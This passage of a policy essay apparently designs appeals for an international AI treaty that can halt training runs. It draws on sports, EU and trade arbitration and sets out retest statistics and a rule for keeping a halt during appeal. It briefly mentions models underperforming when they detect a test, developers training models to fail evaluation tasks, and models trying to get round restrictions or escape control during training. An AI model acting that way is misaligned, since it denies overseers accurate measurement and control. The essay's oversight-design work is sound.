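CAS has its seat in Switzerland, so appeals against its awards go to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which mainly considers whether the procedure was fair and whether the award violates basic principles of public policy. The Chinese swimmer Sun Yang challenged CAS awards on both grounds.

In September 2018 the swimmer Sun Yang refused to let testers leave his home with his samples because he doubted their credentials. The swimming federation cleared him, and WADA appealed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years (*Sun Yang is found guilty of a doping offense*, 2020). Sun then found offensive tweets about Chinese people that the presiding arbitrator had posted in 2018 and 2019. In December 2020 the Swiss court annulled the award because it found the doubts about the arbitrator's impartiality objectively justified, according to Schellenberg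 Wittmer's *CAS award in Sun Yang case annulled for arbitrator bias* (2021).

The other two arbitrators stepped down, and three new ones heard the case by video in May 2021. They found that Sun had committed the violations, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS decision in the matter World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Sun Yang* (2021). His ban fell to four years and three months, mainly because the rules had since changed and no longer required panels to double the penalty for a second offence. Sun appealed again and lost. The Swiss court could not freely review the merits, according to Doping.nl, a database of doping decisions.

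The courts caught the bias only after the award, and correcting it took sixteen months. A Chinese developer whose arbitrator had a similar record would have spent those months under a halt. An AI treaty could require candidates for arbitrator to disclose their public statements before appointment, which is cheaper than a second hearing.

Two European courts decided in 2025 that the usual review of CAS awards is too shallow. The first case concerned Caster Semenya, a South African runner who challenged a rule requiring her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in women's events. By 15 votes to 2, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had denied her a fair hearing (*Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing*, 2025). It reasoned that the Swiss court owed her a "particularly rigorous examination" because the sports body had imposed CAS on her and the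 case touched her fundamental rights. CAS had left open how hard it would be for athletes to stay below the testosterone limit, and the Swiss court had not pursued this decisive question.

Three weeks later the EU's highest court ruled in the case of RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club. FIFA, football's world governing body, had punished the club for selling an investor a share of its players' economic rights. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the sanctions, and Belgian courts then treated the matter as closed. The EU court ruled that national courts must be able to examine CAS awards in depth against EU public policy and to grant temporary relief (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Football*, 2025). ICAS (2025), the council that runs CAS, stressed that this review covers public policy only, although an adviser to the EU court had proposed testing awards against all EU law.

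Since July 2026, the statutes of UEFA, European football's governing body, have allowed CAS cases to have their legal seat in Dublin, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Dublin expected as the venue for CAS Sports Arbitrations after UEFA Reform* (2026). Irish courts, unlike Swiss ones, can refer questions to the EU court. The Seraing ruling cannot be the whole reason for the change, because UEFA had already allowed Dublin for one kind of dispute in 2024.

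Both rulings depended on the fact that someone else had chosen arbitration for the athlete or the club. A developer would be in the same position if its government accepted arbitration by ratifying a treaty. Drafters who want European states to join should assume that those states' courts will review the reasoning behind an award, and should require arbitrators to answer every technical question that could change the result.

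### A second sample of a model

Making a B sample of a model is easy because a computer can exactly copy its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. When the laboratory begins its test, it would freeze a copy and record its hash, a short code that changes if even one of the numbers changes. Anyone could later use the hash to confirm that the second laboratory had the same model. Unlike urine, frozen weights don't degrade or run out, and the developer's later training does not affect them. The laboratory would also have to save the software around the model, including its instructions, tools and safety filters, since the same weights can perform quite differently without them.

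Custody of the weights is harder to arrange, because they may be worth billions and neither Washington nor Beijing would send a copy to the other. The frozen copy could stay in the developer's data centre, on a machine that starts only with keys from both the developer and the authority. The second laboratory's staff would travel there to retest the model.

The laboratory that does the retest should not be the one that made the finding. Sport can use the same laboratory for both bottles of an athlete's sample because the most likely errors are mix-ups and contamination, which a repeat test can catch. In AI the more likely error is a poor choice of method, and the same team would probably make the same choice twice.

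The authority also needs a second sample of tasks. Before the first test, it could draw two sets of 200 from one large pool and seal the second. Both sets would have to stay hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to fail any tasks the developer had seen. Once the weights are frozen, the developer can no longer do this, so the authority could show it the first set after the test and let it object to particular tasks.

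The first laboratory would keep a record of how it elicited the model's abilities, listing every instruction and tool it gave the model, the number of attempts at each task, any extra training, and the hours and computing power it used. The second laboratory would follow this record exactly, then try its own best methods, and report the two scores separately. The first score would show whether the original result can be reproduced, and the second how much that result depended on the original method.

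### How much a second score proves

Even a perfectly repeated test would usually give a different score. If a model passes 56 per cent of a large pool of tasks, its score on 200 tasks drawn at random from that pool has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.56 × 0.44), or about 7, so about 19 times in 20 it would fall between 98 and 126. The appeals process therefore needs a rule for combining the original score with the retest score, and the choice of rule matters most for models near the threshold.

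Treaty drafters could copy the rule used in sport and uphold the finding only if the second test also reaches the trigger. Or they could combine the results of both tests and uphold it if the model passes at least 200 of the 400 tasks. The table gives the chance of each outcome, assuming that both laboratories use the same method on fresh tasks and that the developer always asks for a retest.

| Share of the whole pool the model can pass | First test finds the trigger met | Finding survives if the second test must confirm it | Finding survives if the scores are added |
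|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 14% | 2% | 4% |
| 48% | 31% | 10% | 16% |
| 52% | 74% | 54% | 67% |
| 56% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The sporting rule favours the accused. A model that can really pass 48 per cent of the tasks should not be halted, and under this rule it would stay halted only one time in ten. But a model that can pass 52 per cent would avoid a halt almost half the time. Sport can tolerate that because the harm from a missed cheat is that someone else loses a medal. States that fear a catastrophe would probably prefer to add the scores.

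Anti-doping rules also allow for error in the first test. For substances banned only above a certain concentration, laboratories must report a negative result unless the reading exceeds a "decision limit" set slightly above the threshold. WADA's guide recommends that the sports body consider readings between the threshold and the limit when it chooses whom to test next. If an AI treaty capped the chance of a false alarm at one in twenty for a model just under its threshold, the decision limit for 200 tasks would be 113. The invented model, with 112, would narrowly avoid a halt and be first in line for another test.

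Repeating only the thirteen passes that the developer disputes, this time without hints, would be cheaper than a full second test, but the result would depend on the number of attempts. The other 99 passes stand, so one unaided pass would bring the score back to 100 and uphold the finding. If the model had a one-in-ten chance on each task with a single attempt, it would pass at least one about three times in four. With 300 attempts at each, it would almost certainly succeed. A partial retest also can't raise the score, because it repeats only the model's successes, so the authority could fairly ask to repeat the 88 failures too. A full second test avoids a dispute over which tasks to repeat.

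### Where the comparison breaks

The arithmetic holds only if the model makes the same effort in both tests. A model may underperform when it detects a test, and it may detect one laboratory's test but not the other's. The testers' effort can also differ, and a change of prompts could easily move the score by more than the seven or so passes attributable to chance. A test score is a lower bound on ability, so a second laboratory's score of 90 does not show that the first laboratory's score of 112 was wrong.

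Anti-doping has a milder version of this problem. According to WADA's guide, an A sample result is not necessarily wrong when the B sample fails to confirm it. The sports body can no longer use the two samples to prove that the substance was present, but it can still charge the athlete with using the substance based on one sample if it can satisfactorily explain why the other did not match.

An AI treaty could adopt that exception as its main rule. When both laboratories follow the same recorded procedure, the difference between their scores is mostly luck, and adding the scores is fair. When they follow different procedures, the higher score should stand unless the developer can show that some of the passes behind it were not genuine. The authority would have to explain the gap, for example by showing that the second laboratory allowed 10 attempts and the first allowed 300.

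A retest can also find more ability than the first test did. An athlete risks little by having the B bottle tested, but a developer could ask for a retest because of thirteen hints and learn that its model passes 130 tasks without any. The halt should then continue, since its purpose is to contain a dangerous model and the laboratory's mistake has not made the model safer. The authority should still pay for the retest if the first test did include the hints. The risk of a worse result would discourage developers from filing weak challenges to buy time, but it might also discourage some good ones, particularly from small companies that have never tested the limits of their own models.

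The lack of an agreed reference method is the most serious gap. Chemists can check their instruments against a purchased reference material, a substance of known identity and purity, but nobody can buy a model with a precisely known level of some dangerous skill. Two AI laboratories could therefore follow their own procedures perfectly and still disagree, and arbitrators would have no standard for judging either of them wrong.

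States could build a partial substitute before the treaty takes effect. Developers could train small models with and without a particular skill, and the authority could send frozen copies to every laboratory without saying which had the skill. It would do this several times a year, as WADA does with its blind samples, and publish how much the scores varied. If laboratories using the same procedure differed by 20 passes on the same model, states would know that a score of 112 could not support a halt, and could set the decision limit accordingly. Small models would be an imperfect guide to large ones, which are more likely to detect that they are being tested.

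The laboratory presumption should not apply until those results are available. In the invented case, it would require the developer to show departures that could have accounted for all thirteen disputed passes. That is reasonable when the laboratory has identified blind samples correctly for years. A new AI laboratory would have no such record, so until it had one, the authority should have to prove that each disputed pass was genuine.

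## Whether the halt continues during an appeal

The five candidates for final authority differ first on what a developer may do while it waits for a ruling. At the WTO, a government that loses before a panel can keep its measure in place until the appeal ends. UN sanctions stay in force throughout the Ombudsperson's review. In sport, a positive test for one of the more serious substances leads to a provisional suspension, which a hearing panel can lift early. If an AI treaty followed the WTO, the developer of the model with 112 passes could keep training during its appeal. If it followed the UN, training would remain halted, and if it followed sport, a judge would decide whether training could resume.

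If an appeal has suspensive effect, the halt is lifted until the ruling. A developer with 60 days of training left would then finish the model a month before the ruling in a 90-day appeal, so the ruling would come too late to stop the training run.

### Rules in force elsewhere

Under Article 278 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), a contested decision stays in force during a court challenge unless the court orders a suspension because circumstances require it. In a case brought in 2019, the General Court explained that judges presume EU institutions act lawfully, so they suspend decisions only in exceptional cases.

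An applicant has to show that it has a plausible case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable damage before the ruling, and that the balance of interests is in its favour. It loses if it fails on any one of these. The General Court (2025) refused Spain a suspension in a dispute over international coach and bus services because it found no urgency.

The closest EU equivalent to a trigger finding is the designation of "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission designates very large online platforms, mainly on the basis of numerical thresholds, and they then have extra duties. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, asked the court to suspend its designation and lost in February 2024. The judges held that it had not proved urgency and did not consider whether it had a plausible case, according to Chambers' *TikTok's request for suspension of gatekeeper status under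 Digital Markets Act dismissed*. Apple was designated in September 2023, but its challenge over the App Store and iOS was not decided until July 2026, when it lost, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026).

Meta won its case over Facebook Marketplace too late for the ruling to matter much. The General Court annulled Marketplace's designation in June 2026 (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026). The Commission had already ended the designation in April 2025 and called the ruling's impact "limited" (Agence Europe, *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper*, 2026). A developer with a sound objection could likewise win its appeal after its model had become obsolete.

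EU judges can also suspend part of a decision. In 2012 the General Court's president suspended Greece's obligation to recover money it had paid out but left the rest of the Commission's decision in force, according to a later judgment on Lexploria, a legal research site. A journal article, *Availability of interim measures before the General Court*, finds that the judges have become more flexible about granting relief but questions two remaining limits, including one on how applicants must prove harm.

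When the EU's General Court annuls a regulation and the losing side appeals, the annulment takes effect only if the appeal fails, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission / Rusal Armenal* (2014) explains. Yassin Kadi's victory in September 2010 therefore could not by itself unfreeze his assets. An AI treaty also needs a rule on whether a halt continues during an appeal, because the authority may want to appeal when a review body cancels its finding.

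In international aviation, whether a decision stays in effect during an appeal depends on its subject. The Chicago Convention, which governs civil air transport, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), run by a council of states. Under Article 86, reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a council decision on whether an airline is complying with the convention stays in effect during an appeal, unless the council decides otherwise. An appeal on any other matter suspends the decision. A plausible reason for the difference is that an unsafe airline could have a crash before the appeal is decided, while most disputes between governments are less urgent.

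National regulators have acted on similar reasoning. In 1979, US officials withdrew the DC-10 airliner's certificate and then banned foreign DC-10s from American airspace without notice or a hearing, according to a court judgment on Justia. Several foreign governments then provisionally suspended their own DC-10 certificates.

An AI treaty that copied Article 86 would keep a trigger finding in force during an appeal but suspend the authority's other orders, such as a fine or a demand that a state give up chips. An order to delete a model's weights should wait until the appeal is decided, because the reviewers need the weights for a retest and nobody can restore them if the appeal succeeds.

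States would still argue about which category a decision belongs to. In a 1972 case between India and Pakistan, the International Court of Justice first had to decide whether a council's decision that it had power to hear a complaint could be appealed at all. *Separate Opinion of Judge Petrén* notes that Article 86 also sets no time limit for appealing.

### The Valieva case

The Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva was 15 when she gave a urine sample at her national championships in St Petersburg on 25 December 2021. A laboratory in Stockholm took 44 days to report that it contained trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. On the day of the report, 7 February 2022, she skated in the team event at the Beijing Winter Olympics and won gold.

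RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, suspended Valieva the next day, as its rules required. Its disciplinary committee lifted the suspension a day later. WADA, the International Skating Union and the International Olympic Committee appealed to a temporary CAS panel that hears urgent cases at the Games, and the panel ruled against them within about a week. WADA (2022) complained on 15 February, before it had seen the panel's reasons, that the arbitrators appeared not to have applied the terms of its code. Valieva was one of the favourites in the individual event but won no medal in it, according to Meduza's *Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva reportedly returns to coach Eteri Tutberidze* (2026).

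The main case took almost two more years. RUSADA's committee ruled in December 2022 and sent out its reasons in January. RUSADA itself, the skating union and WADA all appealed to CAS, which held hearings in September and November 2023. Valieva argued that her grandfather had made her a strawberry dessert on a chopping board where he crushed his pills. The panel found no concrete evidence for this. On 29 January 2024 it banned her for four years from the date of her sample and disqualified all her results since then, according to CAS (2024).

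The two CAS panels also treated her age differently. The panel at the Games gave her the benefit of being a "Protected Person", a status for young athletes, on the limited evidence available in the first days. The final panel held that she had not shown that the violation was unintentional, so the rules gave no basis for treating her differently from an adult.

The final ruling could not undo everything. Officials had postponed the team medal ceremony, and it still had not taken place two years later. The ban ran to the end of 2025, so it was more than half over when the panel announced it, as *Court of Arbitration for Sport hands Kamila Valieva four-year suspension* explains. Valieva has been competing again since January 2026.

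The temporary panel did face a dilemma. If it had kept her out and the doping charge had later collapsed, nobody could have restaged the Olympics for her. Sports authorities can, however, strike a result from the record and give the medal to someone else. A developer that keeps training during its appeal ends up with a finished model, and an order to delete that model would not remove stolen copies or undo harm it had already caused.

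Under WADA's 2027 code, a mandatory provisional suspension may end early if the athlete shows that the case is "likely" to end in a finding of no violation or no fault, or in a reprimand over a contaminated source. WADA defines "likely" as "somewhat less than balance of probability but substantially more than mere possibility", and requires concrete evidence. A suspension may also end once it has lasted longer than the ban the sports body is seeking. The athlete first applies to the sports body, and a single CAS arbitrator hears any appeal, which may not delay the main case.

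An AI treaty could borrow the single arbitrator. The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for a group of EU countries, goes further. In cases of extreme urgency, its standing judge can suspend a ruling during an appeal at any time and without formalities (IPPT, *Rule 223*). The lower standard of proof suits AI less well, as some arithmetic shows.

### When to keep a halt in force

Let *q* be the chance that the finding is wrong, as the reviewer sees it on the day of the decision. Let *c* be the daily loss from a needless halt. Let *h* be the expected daily harm if training resumes and the finding is right.

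Keeping the halt costs *c* a day if the finding is wrong, so the expected daily loss is *qc*. Lifting it costs *h* a day if the finding is right, so the expected daily loss is (1 − *q*)*h*. The reviewer should keep the halt when

(1 − *q*)*h* > *qc*, which is the same as *q* < *h* / (*h* + *c*).

If *h* is ten times *c*, the threshold is 10/11, so the halt should stand unless the reviewer is more than about 91 per cent sure that the finding was wrong. If *h* and *c* are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. WADA's definition of "likely" sets the threshold slightly below 50 per cent, which implies that a day of wrongful suspension does at least as much harm as a day of competition by someone who doped. That may be reasonable in skating, but states that adopted the same wording for AI would be accepting that a day of wrongly halting a safe model does at least as much harm as a day of letting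 a dangerous one continue.

In the invented case, the finding is wrong only if none of the thirteen disputed passes should count. Suppose the reviewer thinks each one has a 90 per cent chance of being tainted by a hint. If the passes are independent, the chance that all thirteen are tainted is 0.9 to the thirteenth power, or about 25 per cent, so the halt continues. If one tester pasted the same hint into all thirteen tasks, either all of the passes are tainted or none are, and *q* is 90 per cent. That is still just under the threshold, so the reviewer would need a little more evidence, perhaps the tester's admission, before lifting the halt.

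The formula treats training as harmless if the finding is wrong, although a model that scores 99 is nearly as capable as one that scores 100. A reviewer should accept that simplification because the states, by choosing the trigger, decided that the risk below it was worth taking.

### Harm that nobody can undo

If harm and cost both build up daily, the length of the appeal does not affect the threshold, because it multiplies both equally. But irreversible harm can arrive all at once, for example when the run finishes and someone steals the model. Suppose that expected harm is *H* and the appeal lasts *D* days. If the run would finish before the ruling, the halt should stand when *q* < *H* / (*H* + *cD*).

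Suppose *H* is as bad as 3,000 days of needless halt. If the appeal takes 90 days, the reviewer should lift the halt only if more than 97 per cent sure that the finding was wrong. If it takes 30 days, the reviewer should be more than 99 per cent sure, because a needless halt would do a third as much harm and the possible catastrophe is just as large.

If the ruling will come before the run can finish, letting the run continue for a few weeks risks much less, because the authority can still stop it after winning. This would justify lifting some halts, but only where the danger lies in the finished model. If the worry is that the model might escape control during training, or that thieves might take a half-trained copy, the harm can happen on any day before the ruling.

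Reviewers also learn more as the case goes on. A reviewer who keeps the halt for a week can still lift it when the retest result arrives, but lifting it now may leave nothing to halt by then. This is a reason to keep a halt briefly even when *q* is somewhat above the threshold, provided that decisive evidence is due soon.

A needless halt can also cause irreversible harm, because a developer may permanently lose customers, staff or a technical lead. Compensation can cover some of this loss, but it can't help people killed by a dangerous model.

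### Weak appeals

If an appeal automatically suspends the halt, a developer has reason to appeal even when it expects to lose. Suppose each day of training is worth $5 million to the developer, an appeal takes 90 days, and the lawyers and experts cost $3 million. Appealing would gain the developer $450 million worth of training, whatever the ruling. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to appeal every finding and then ask for more time.

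Letting the halt stand would not end weak appeals. If winning would restore 200 days of training worth $1 billion, even a 1 per cent chance of success would be worth more than the $3 million. But the developer would want a quick ruling, and a hopeless appeal would waste the reviewers' time without letting a dangerous run continue.

The WTO's record fits this reasoning, since members appealed about two-thirds of panel reports. Some of those governments no doubt thought they were right, so the figure does not show how many were appealing to cause delay. The appeals into the void are clearer evidence, because a government that appeals to a body without judges cannot be hoping to win.

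### What a standing halt costs

If the halt continues during an appeal, the authority has little reason to hurry, and temporary orders can last for years. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp while it investigated the company's policy there. Its competition chief said it had to act when "the damage can happen quickly". The order may run until June 2029 or until the investigation ends, and the investigation has no deadline (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal, but under EU law an appeal does not automatically suspend the order.

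A halt can also outlast the reasons for it. The developer may have removed the dangerous ability, or a better test may have cast doubt on the original test, but the order stays in place because nobody has to review it. An expiry date, like the 30-day lapse of emergency changes in MIRI's draft treaty, would force the authority to act. The developer should also be able to ask for relief again whenever the facts change, since new evidence alters *q*.

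A mistaken halt also helps rivals. If American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke estimates, a 90-day halt on American training alone would shorten that lead by three months. That loss belongs in *c*. The danger may also grow if the rival that catches up is less careful, and a reviewer should subtract that extra danger from *h* because the halt would cause it. Both corrections shrink if the treaty applies the same trigger to every leading developer, since the rival would soon face a halt too.

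A reviewer can reduce these costs without letting training resume. The weights could stay locked on the kind of two-key machine suggested for retests, while safety researchers study the model under supervision. The developer could look for the source of the dangerous ability and test ways to remove it. It could also use its idle chips to train models below the treaty's compute threshold.

The formula extends to such partial measures. If an activity would restore a share *s* of the developer's losses from the halt and a share *r* of the danger, the reviewer should allow it when *qsc* > (1 − *q*)*rh*. If *h* is ten times *c* and *q* is 30 per cent, *s* has to be more than 23 times *r*. Supervised safety work that restored 30 per cent of the value and 1 per cent of the danger would pass. Training at half speed would restore about half of each and would fail. The share *r* is hard to know because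 some safety research involves further training, which can make a model more capable.

### Putting numbers on h and c

The cost *c* is the easier of the two to estimate. Developers know what they pay for chips and staff, and a halt wastes only part of that, because the chips can do other work and a paused run can resume from a saved copy. Anthropic's training pause in September 2026 and the US government's limits on new releases should also have left records that independent accountants could use to measure the cost of a delay. Developers would have a motive to exaggerate the cost, so the treaty should require audited figures before any finding is made.

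The evidence useful for estimating *h* depends on what triggered the halt. If the danger is that criminals could use the model's weapons-related skill, little harm can follow while the weights are secure, so the authority should hire attackers to try to steal them. If the danger is that the model might act against its developers during training, the evidence would come from records of earlier runs, which would show how often models tried to get around their restrictions, how quickly staff noticed, and how much test scores rose with each further day of training.

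Such evidence can narrow the estimate of *h*, but it cannot directly measure the chance of an event that has never happened. Suppose a needless halt costs $10 million a day and the states put the harm from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. The threshold then depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is on each day of further training.

| Daily chance of catastrophe if the finding is right | *h* per day | Lift the halt only if the chance that the finding is wrong exceeds |
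|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 99% |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about such small probabilities, which is enough to move the threshold from 9 to 91 per cent. If each reviewer chose *h*, the outcome would therefore depend on who was on duty. The states could instead agree on a ratio of *h* to *c* for each trigger when they write the treaty, and revise it as the security tests and training records come in. A clause requiring a reviewer to be 90 per cent sure before lifting a halt would set *h* at nine times *c*, even if the negotiators had never discussed either number.

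## How fast review can be

A quick ruling reduces the harm from wrongly imposing or lifting a halt. Some reviewers rule within days, but several of the procedures in earlier sections took months or years, so it is reasonable to doubt that international review can keep up with AI. A short official deadline doesn't explain why some reviewers are fast.

The table includes three procedures not yet described. The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures, its form of interim relief. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) hears "prompt release" cases about detained ships. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), "rapid response" panels hear complaints about workers' rights at individual workplaces.

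| Procedure | Official limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| CAS panel at the Olympics | 24 hours, unless extended | 4 days in the Chiles case (2024) |
| International Court of Justice, provisional measures | None, but requests take priority over other cases | 1 day in LaGrand (1999), 18 days in Ukraine v. Russia (2022) |
| ITLOS, prompt release | About 30 days | 21 days in Camouco (2000) |
| MPIA appeal | 90 days | 74 and 90 days |
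| WTO Appellate Body appeal | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most | About 90 days on average until 2011, then about 149 up to mid-2018 |
| UN Ombudsperson | 10 months to the report | 12 to 14 months to the decision |
| USMCA rapid response panel | 30 days after inspecting the workplace | 444 days from the request in Atento, 428 in Camino Rojo |

These times don't all cover the same work. WTO appeal judges and MPIA arbitrators start from facts a panel has already established, but a rapid response panel has to establish the facts itself, as would anyone reviewing the thirteen disputed passes.

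### Why some panels rule in days

CAS has sent a temporary tribunal to every Olympics since 1996, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. CAS's rules require the tribunal's arbitrators to stay at the Games and be available at any time. When a complaint arrives, the tribunal's president picks three of them, or one if that seems enough. ArbitralWomen's *The CAS Ad Hoc Division* describes a team of twelve arbitrators, supported by CAS lawyers and three secretaries. An AI treaty would need a similar team on call all year, even though months might pass without a case.

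An Olympic panel normally takes all the evidence at a single hearing, held by video or telephone. It can announce the outcome before writing its reasons, and CAS sometimes does this in ordinary cases too. In October 2026 a panel heard the Russian Ice Hockey Federation's challenge to its exclusion from international tournaments over two days. Four days after the second day, it ordered the teams' readmission, with "grounds to follow" (CAS, 2026).

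When a coastal state detains a foreign ship, for example for illegal fishing, the country where the ship is registered can ask ITLOS to order its release in return for a bond. The judges decide only whether the ship may leave and how large the bond should be. The coastal state's own courts still decide whether anyone broke the law. According to ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews*, the hearing must start within 15 days, each side normally gets one day to speak, and the judgment must follow within 14 days of the hearing. In the Camouco case, which Panama brought against France, ITLOS made its first order on 17 January 2000 and gave judgment on 7 February.

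An AI tribunal could copy this timetable but not the practice behind it of releasing a ship in return for a bond, because the bond protects the coastal state if the shipowner later loses, and money can't protect people from a dangerous model.

A fast ruling also needs fast compliance. In 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. The court ordered a stay the next day, and Arizona executed him a few hours later. In an early case at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), Guinea released the tanker Saiga 80 days after its owners posted the bond, partly because the two governments disagreed about how to carry out the judgment. An AI ruling could avoid some of these problems by specifying exactly what the people who control the developer's locked machines must unlock, and when.

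### Rapid response in name only

The USMCA panel procedure was designed for speed, but it can slow down. One case concerned Atento, a customer-service company accused of interfering with a union at its offices in Pachuca, Mexico. *Panel's Final Determination* (USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel, 2025) includes a full chronology.

The United States asked for a panel on 16 April 2024. Officials drew three panellists by lot from a standing list within six days, and a week later the panel confirmed that the request was valid. Mexico agreed to an inspection on 15 May, about a month after the request, and the case was still on schedule.

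The two governments then exchanged written arguments for six months, from May to November. They set the inspection and hearing for February 2025, but a panellist's close relative fell seriously ill and everyone agreed to postpone both until May. The panel ruled on 4 July, 51 days after the inspection ended. Its ruling ran to more than 130 pages and dealt largely with conflicting testimony.

The panel imposed a page limit mainly on non-parties. Atento was not a party, because only governments can be, so it could file only ten pages, including annexes, about its own workplace. It asked for more and the panel refused. A developer would be in the same position if an AI treaty let only states bring cases, even though it would know the test and the model better than its government did.

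The Camino Rojo case, about a gold and silver mine, was no faster. USTR announced its request for a panel on 12 December 2024 (*United States Requests USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Dispute Settlement Panel*, 2024), and the panel's ruling is dated 13 February 2026 (USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel, *Panel's Final Determination*, 2026). Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour-rights group, says such complaints can take excessively long when a government chooses to delay. Atento's case suggests that ordinary causes add delay too, since a fourth panellist, ready to step in, could have saved three months.

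### What a rival gains

Finke's estimate of a seven-month American lead gives a way to measure what delay costs when a halt stops only American training.

Estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also give a rough measure of how far a rival's models might improve in the meantime. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found signs of faster growth in the most recent models, closer to a doubling every four months.

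| Length of review | Share of a seven-month lead | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 14% | 10% | 19% |
| 90 days | 42% | 34% | 67% |

A day of review therefore uses up almost none of the lead. Thirty days is a real loss, but a developer could recover from it. Ninety days, the limit for a WTO appeal, would use up nearly half the lead, and a review as slow as Camino Rojo would take twice as long as the lead itself.

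These figures probably overstate the loss, since the developer could still do other work and the rival would also have to halt once its model reached the trigger. But if progress has sped up since 2025, the growth columns are too low.

Review at the pace of the Olympic or ITLOS panels would be quick enough for most purposes, but the Ombudsperson's pace would be too slow. The hard part is holding reviewers to the faster timetable when a powerful government wants them to take longer.

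### When the deadline passes

Under WTO rules, an appeal shall "in no case" exceed 90 days, but the rules don't specify what happens if one does. This omission hardly mattered for 15 years. The Appellate Body ruled on time in 87 of its first 101 appeals and obtained the parties' consent to run late in the other 14, according to USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018). In at least ten cases the governments signed "deeming letters", promising to treat a late report as if it had arrived on time.

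In 2011 the Appellate Body's judges began to miss their deadline without asking permission. Pauwelyn and Zhang (2018), in *Busier than ever*, count five late reports out of seven that year. The US government, which was then building its case against the Appellate Body, put the average length of an appeal from May 2014 at 163 days. The rules attached no consequence to lateness, so the judges faced no penalty, and a losing government could question whether a late report still took effect by reverse consensus.

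An AI treaty therefore has to specify a default outcome that takes effect if no ruling arrives in time. Any default gives someone a reason to delay.

| If the deadline passes | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|
| The finding lapses and training resumes | The developer and its home state |
| The finding stands until a ruling arrives | The authority and the developer's rivals |
| Silence counts as approval of a request | Whoever made the request |

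The finding should normally stand, for the same reason a halt should normally stay in force during an appeal. But a rival government could then prolong an American halt by getting one of its nationals onto the panel and having that person miss meetings.

The treaty can reduce that temptation by setting a default outcome for each cause of delay. If the laboratory fails to hand over the logs of a disputed pass within a day, that pass should not count. If the developer refuses access to the frozen weights, it should lose the appeal. If an arbitrator stops taking part, the alternate should step in the same day. If the panel still misses its deadline, a single arbitrator should decide within 48 hours on the documents already filed, with the halt in force until then. That arbitrator should be drawn by lot, so that a government that stalls the panel can't predict who will decide.

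Treating silence as approval works best for small requests. For example, if a developer asks to let safety researchers study the locked model under supervision and the authority does not answer within three days, the work could go ahead. MIRI's draft applies the same idea to whole training runs but lets the agency extend its review indefinitely, so automatic approval may never happen.

### What haste cost Jordan Chiles

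The American gymnast Jordan Chiles won bronze on floor exercise at the Paris Olympics on 5 August 2024, after her coach persuaded the judges to raise her score by 0.1. Coaches have one minute to ask for a review. The Romanian federation went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) the next day and argued that the request had come too late. On 10 August the panel agreed, finding that the coach had taken one minute and four seconds. It restored the old score and ordered the gymnastics federation to reassign the medal, which went to Ana Maria Bărbosu of Romania.

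Sportlegis' *The Jordan Chiles CAS Award from the Paris Olympics* (2026) explains that Chiles learned of the case only on 9 August, one day before the ruling, because CAS had made a mistake in notifying the parties. On 11 August she found out that a documentary crew had filmed the moment, and she sent the footage to the panel that day. The arbitrators could not consider it because their decision had become final when they announced the outcome. They sent out their reasons on 14 August, according to Popović's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court Grants Jordan Chiles Request For Review* (2026).

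In January 2026 Switzerland's highest court partly overturned the ruling and sent the case back to CAS. It found that the recording might change the result, but did not decide that the coach had been on time (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise*, 2026). Field Level Media's *Jordan Chiles to resume competing, eyes 2028 Olympics* (2026) reported in September that Chiles was still waiting for the new ruling, and Black Information Network's *Gymnast Awarded Jordan Chiles' Olympic Bronze Suspended Two Years* (2026) reported that in November she was still fighting for the medal. The litigation over a decision that took four days has so far lasted more than two years.

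In *Jordan Chiles Prevails in Challenge to Arbitration Ruling That Revoked Bronze Medal* (2026), her lawyers at Gibson Dunn blame a "rushed arbitration process". They have a point, though one more day would have been enough for the footage to arrive. She also lost an objection because of the speed. The presiding arbitrator had represented Romania in unrelated cases. Although Chiles had been in the case for only a day, the Swiss court held that she should have at least looked up his CV on the CAS website and raised this during the arbitration.

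It is harder to say how often fast panels get it wrong. Sportlegis calls this the first successful revision of an award by an Olympic panel in nearly three decades of such panels. That record is limited evidence of accuracy, because the Swiss court seldom reopens the facts and many errors would never come to light. The panel's 2022 decision to let Kamila Valieva keep skating also looks worse now that she has lost her results. Slower proceedings can go wrong too, as they did in the first Sun Yang award.

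In a dispute over an AI test, the main risk would be late evidence, such as a chat log showing that a tester had given the model hints. A treaty could require the laboratory to hand over everything at the start and let the arbitrators reopen the case until they issue their reasons. The second rule alone would have allowed the Chiles panel to watch the film.

### Thirty days for 112 passes

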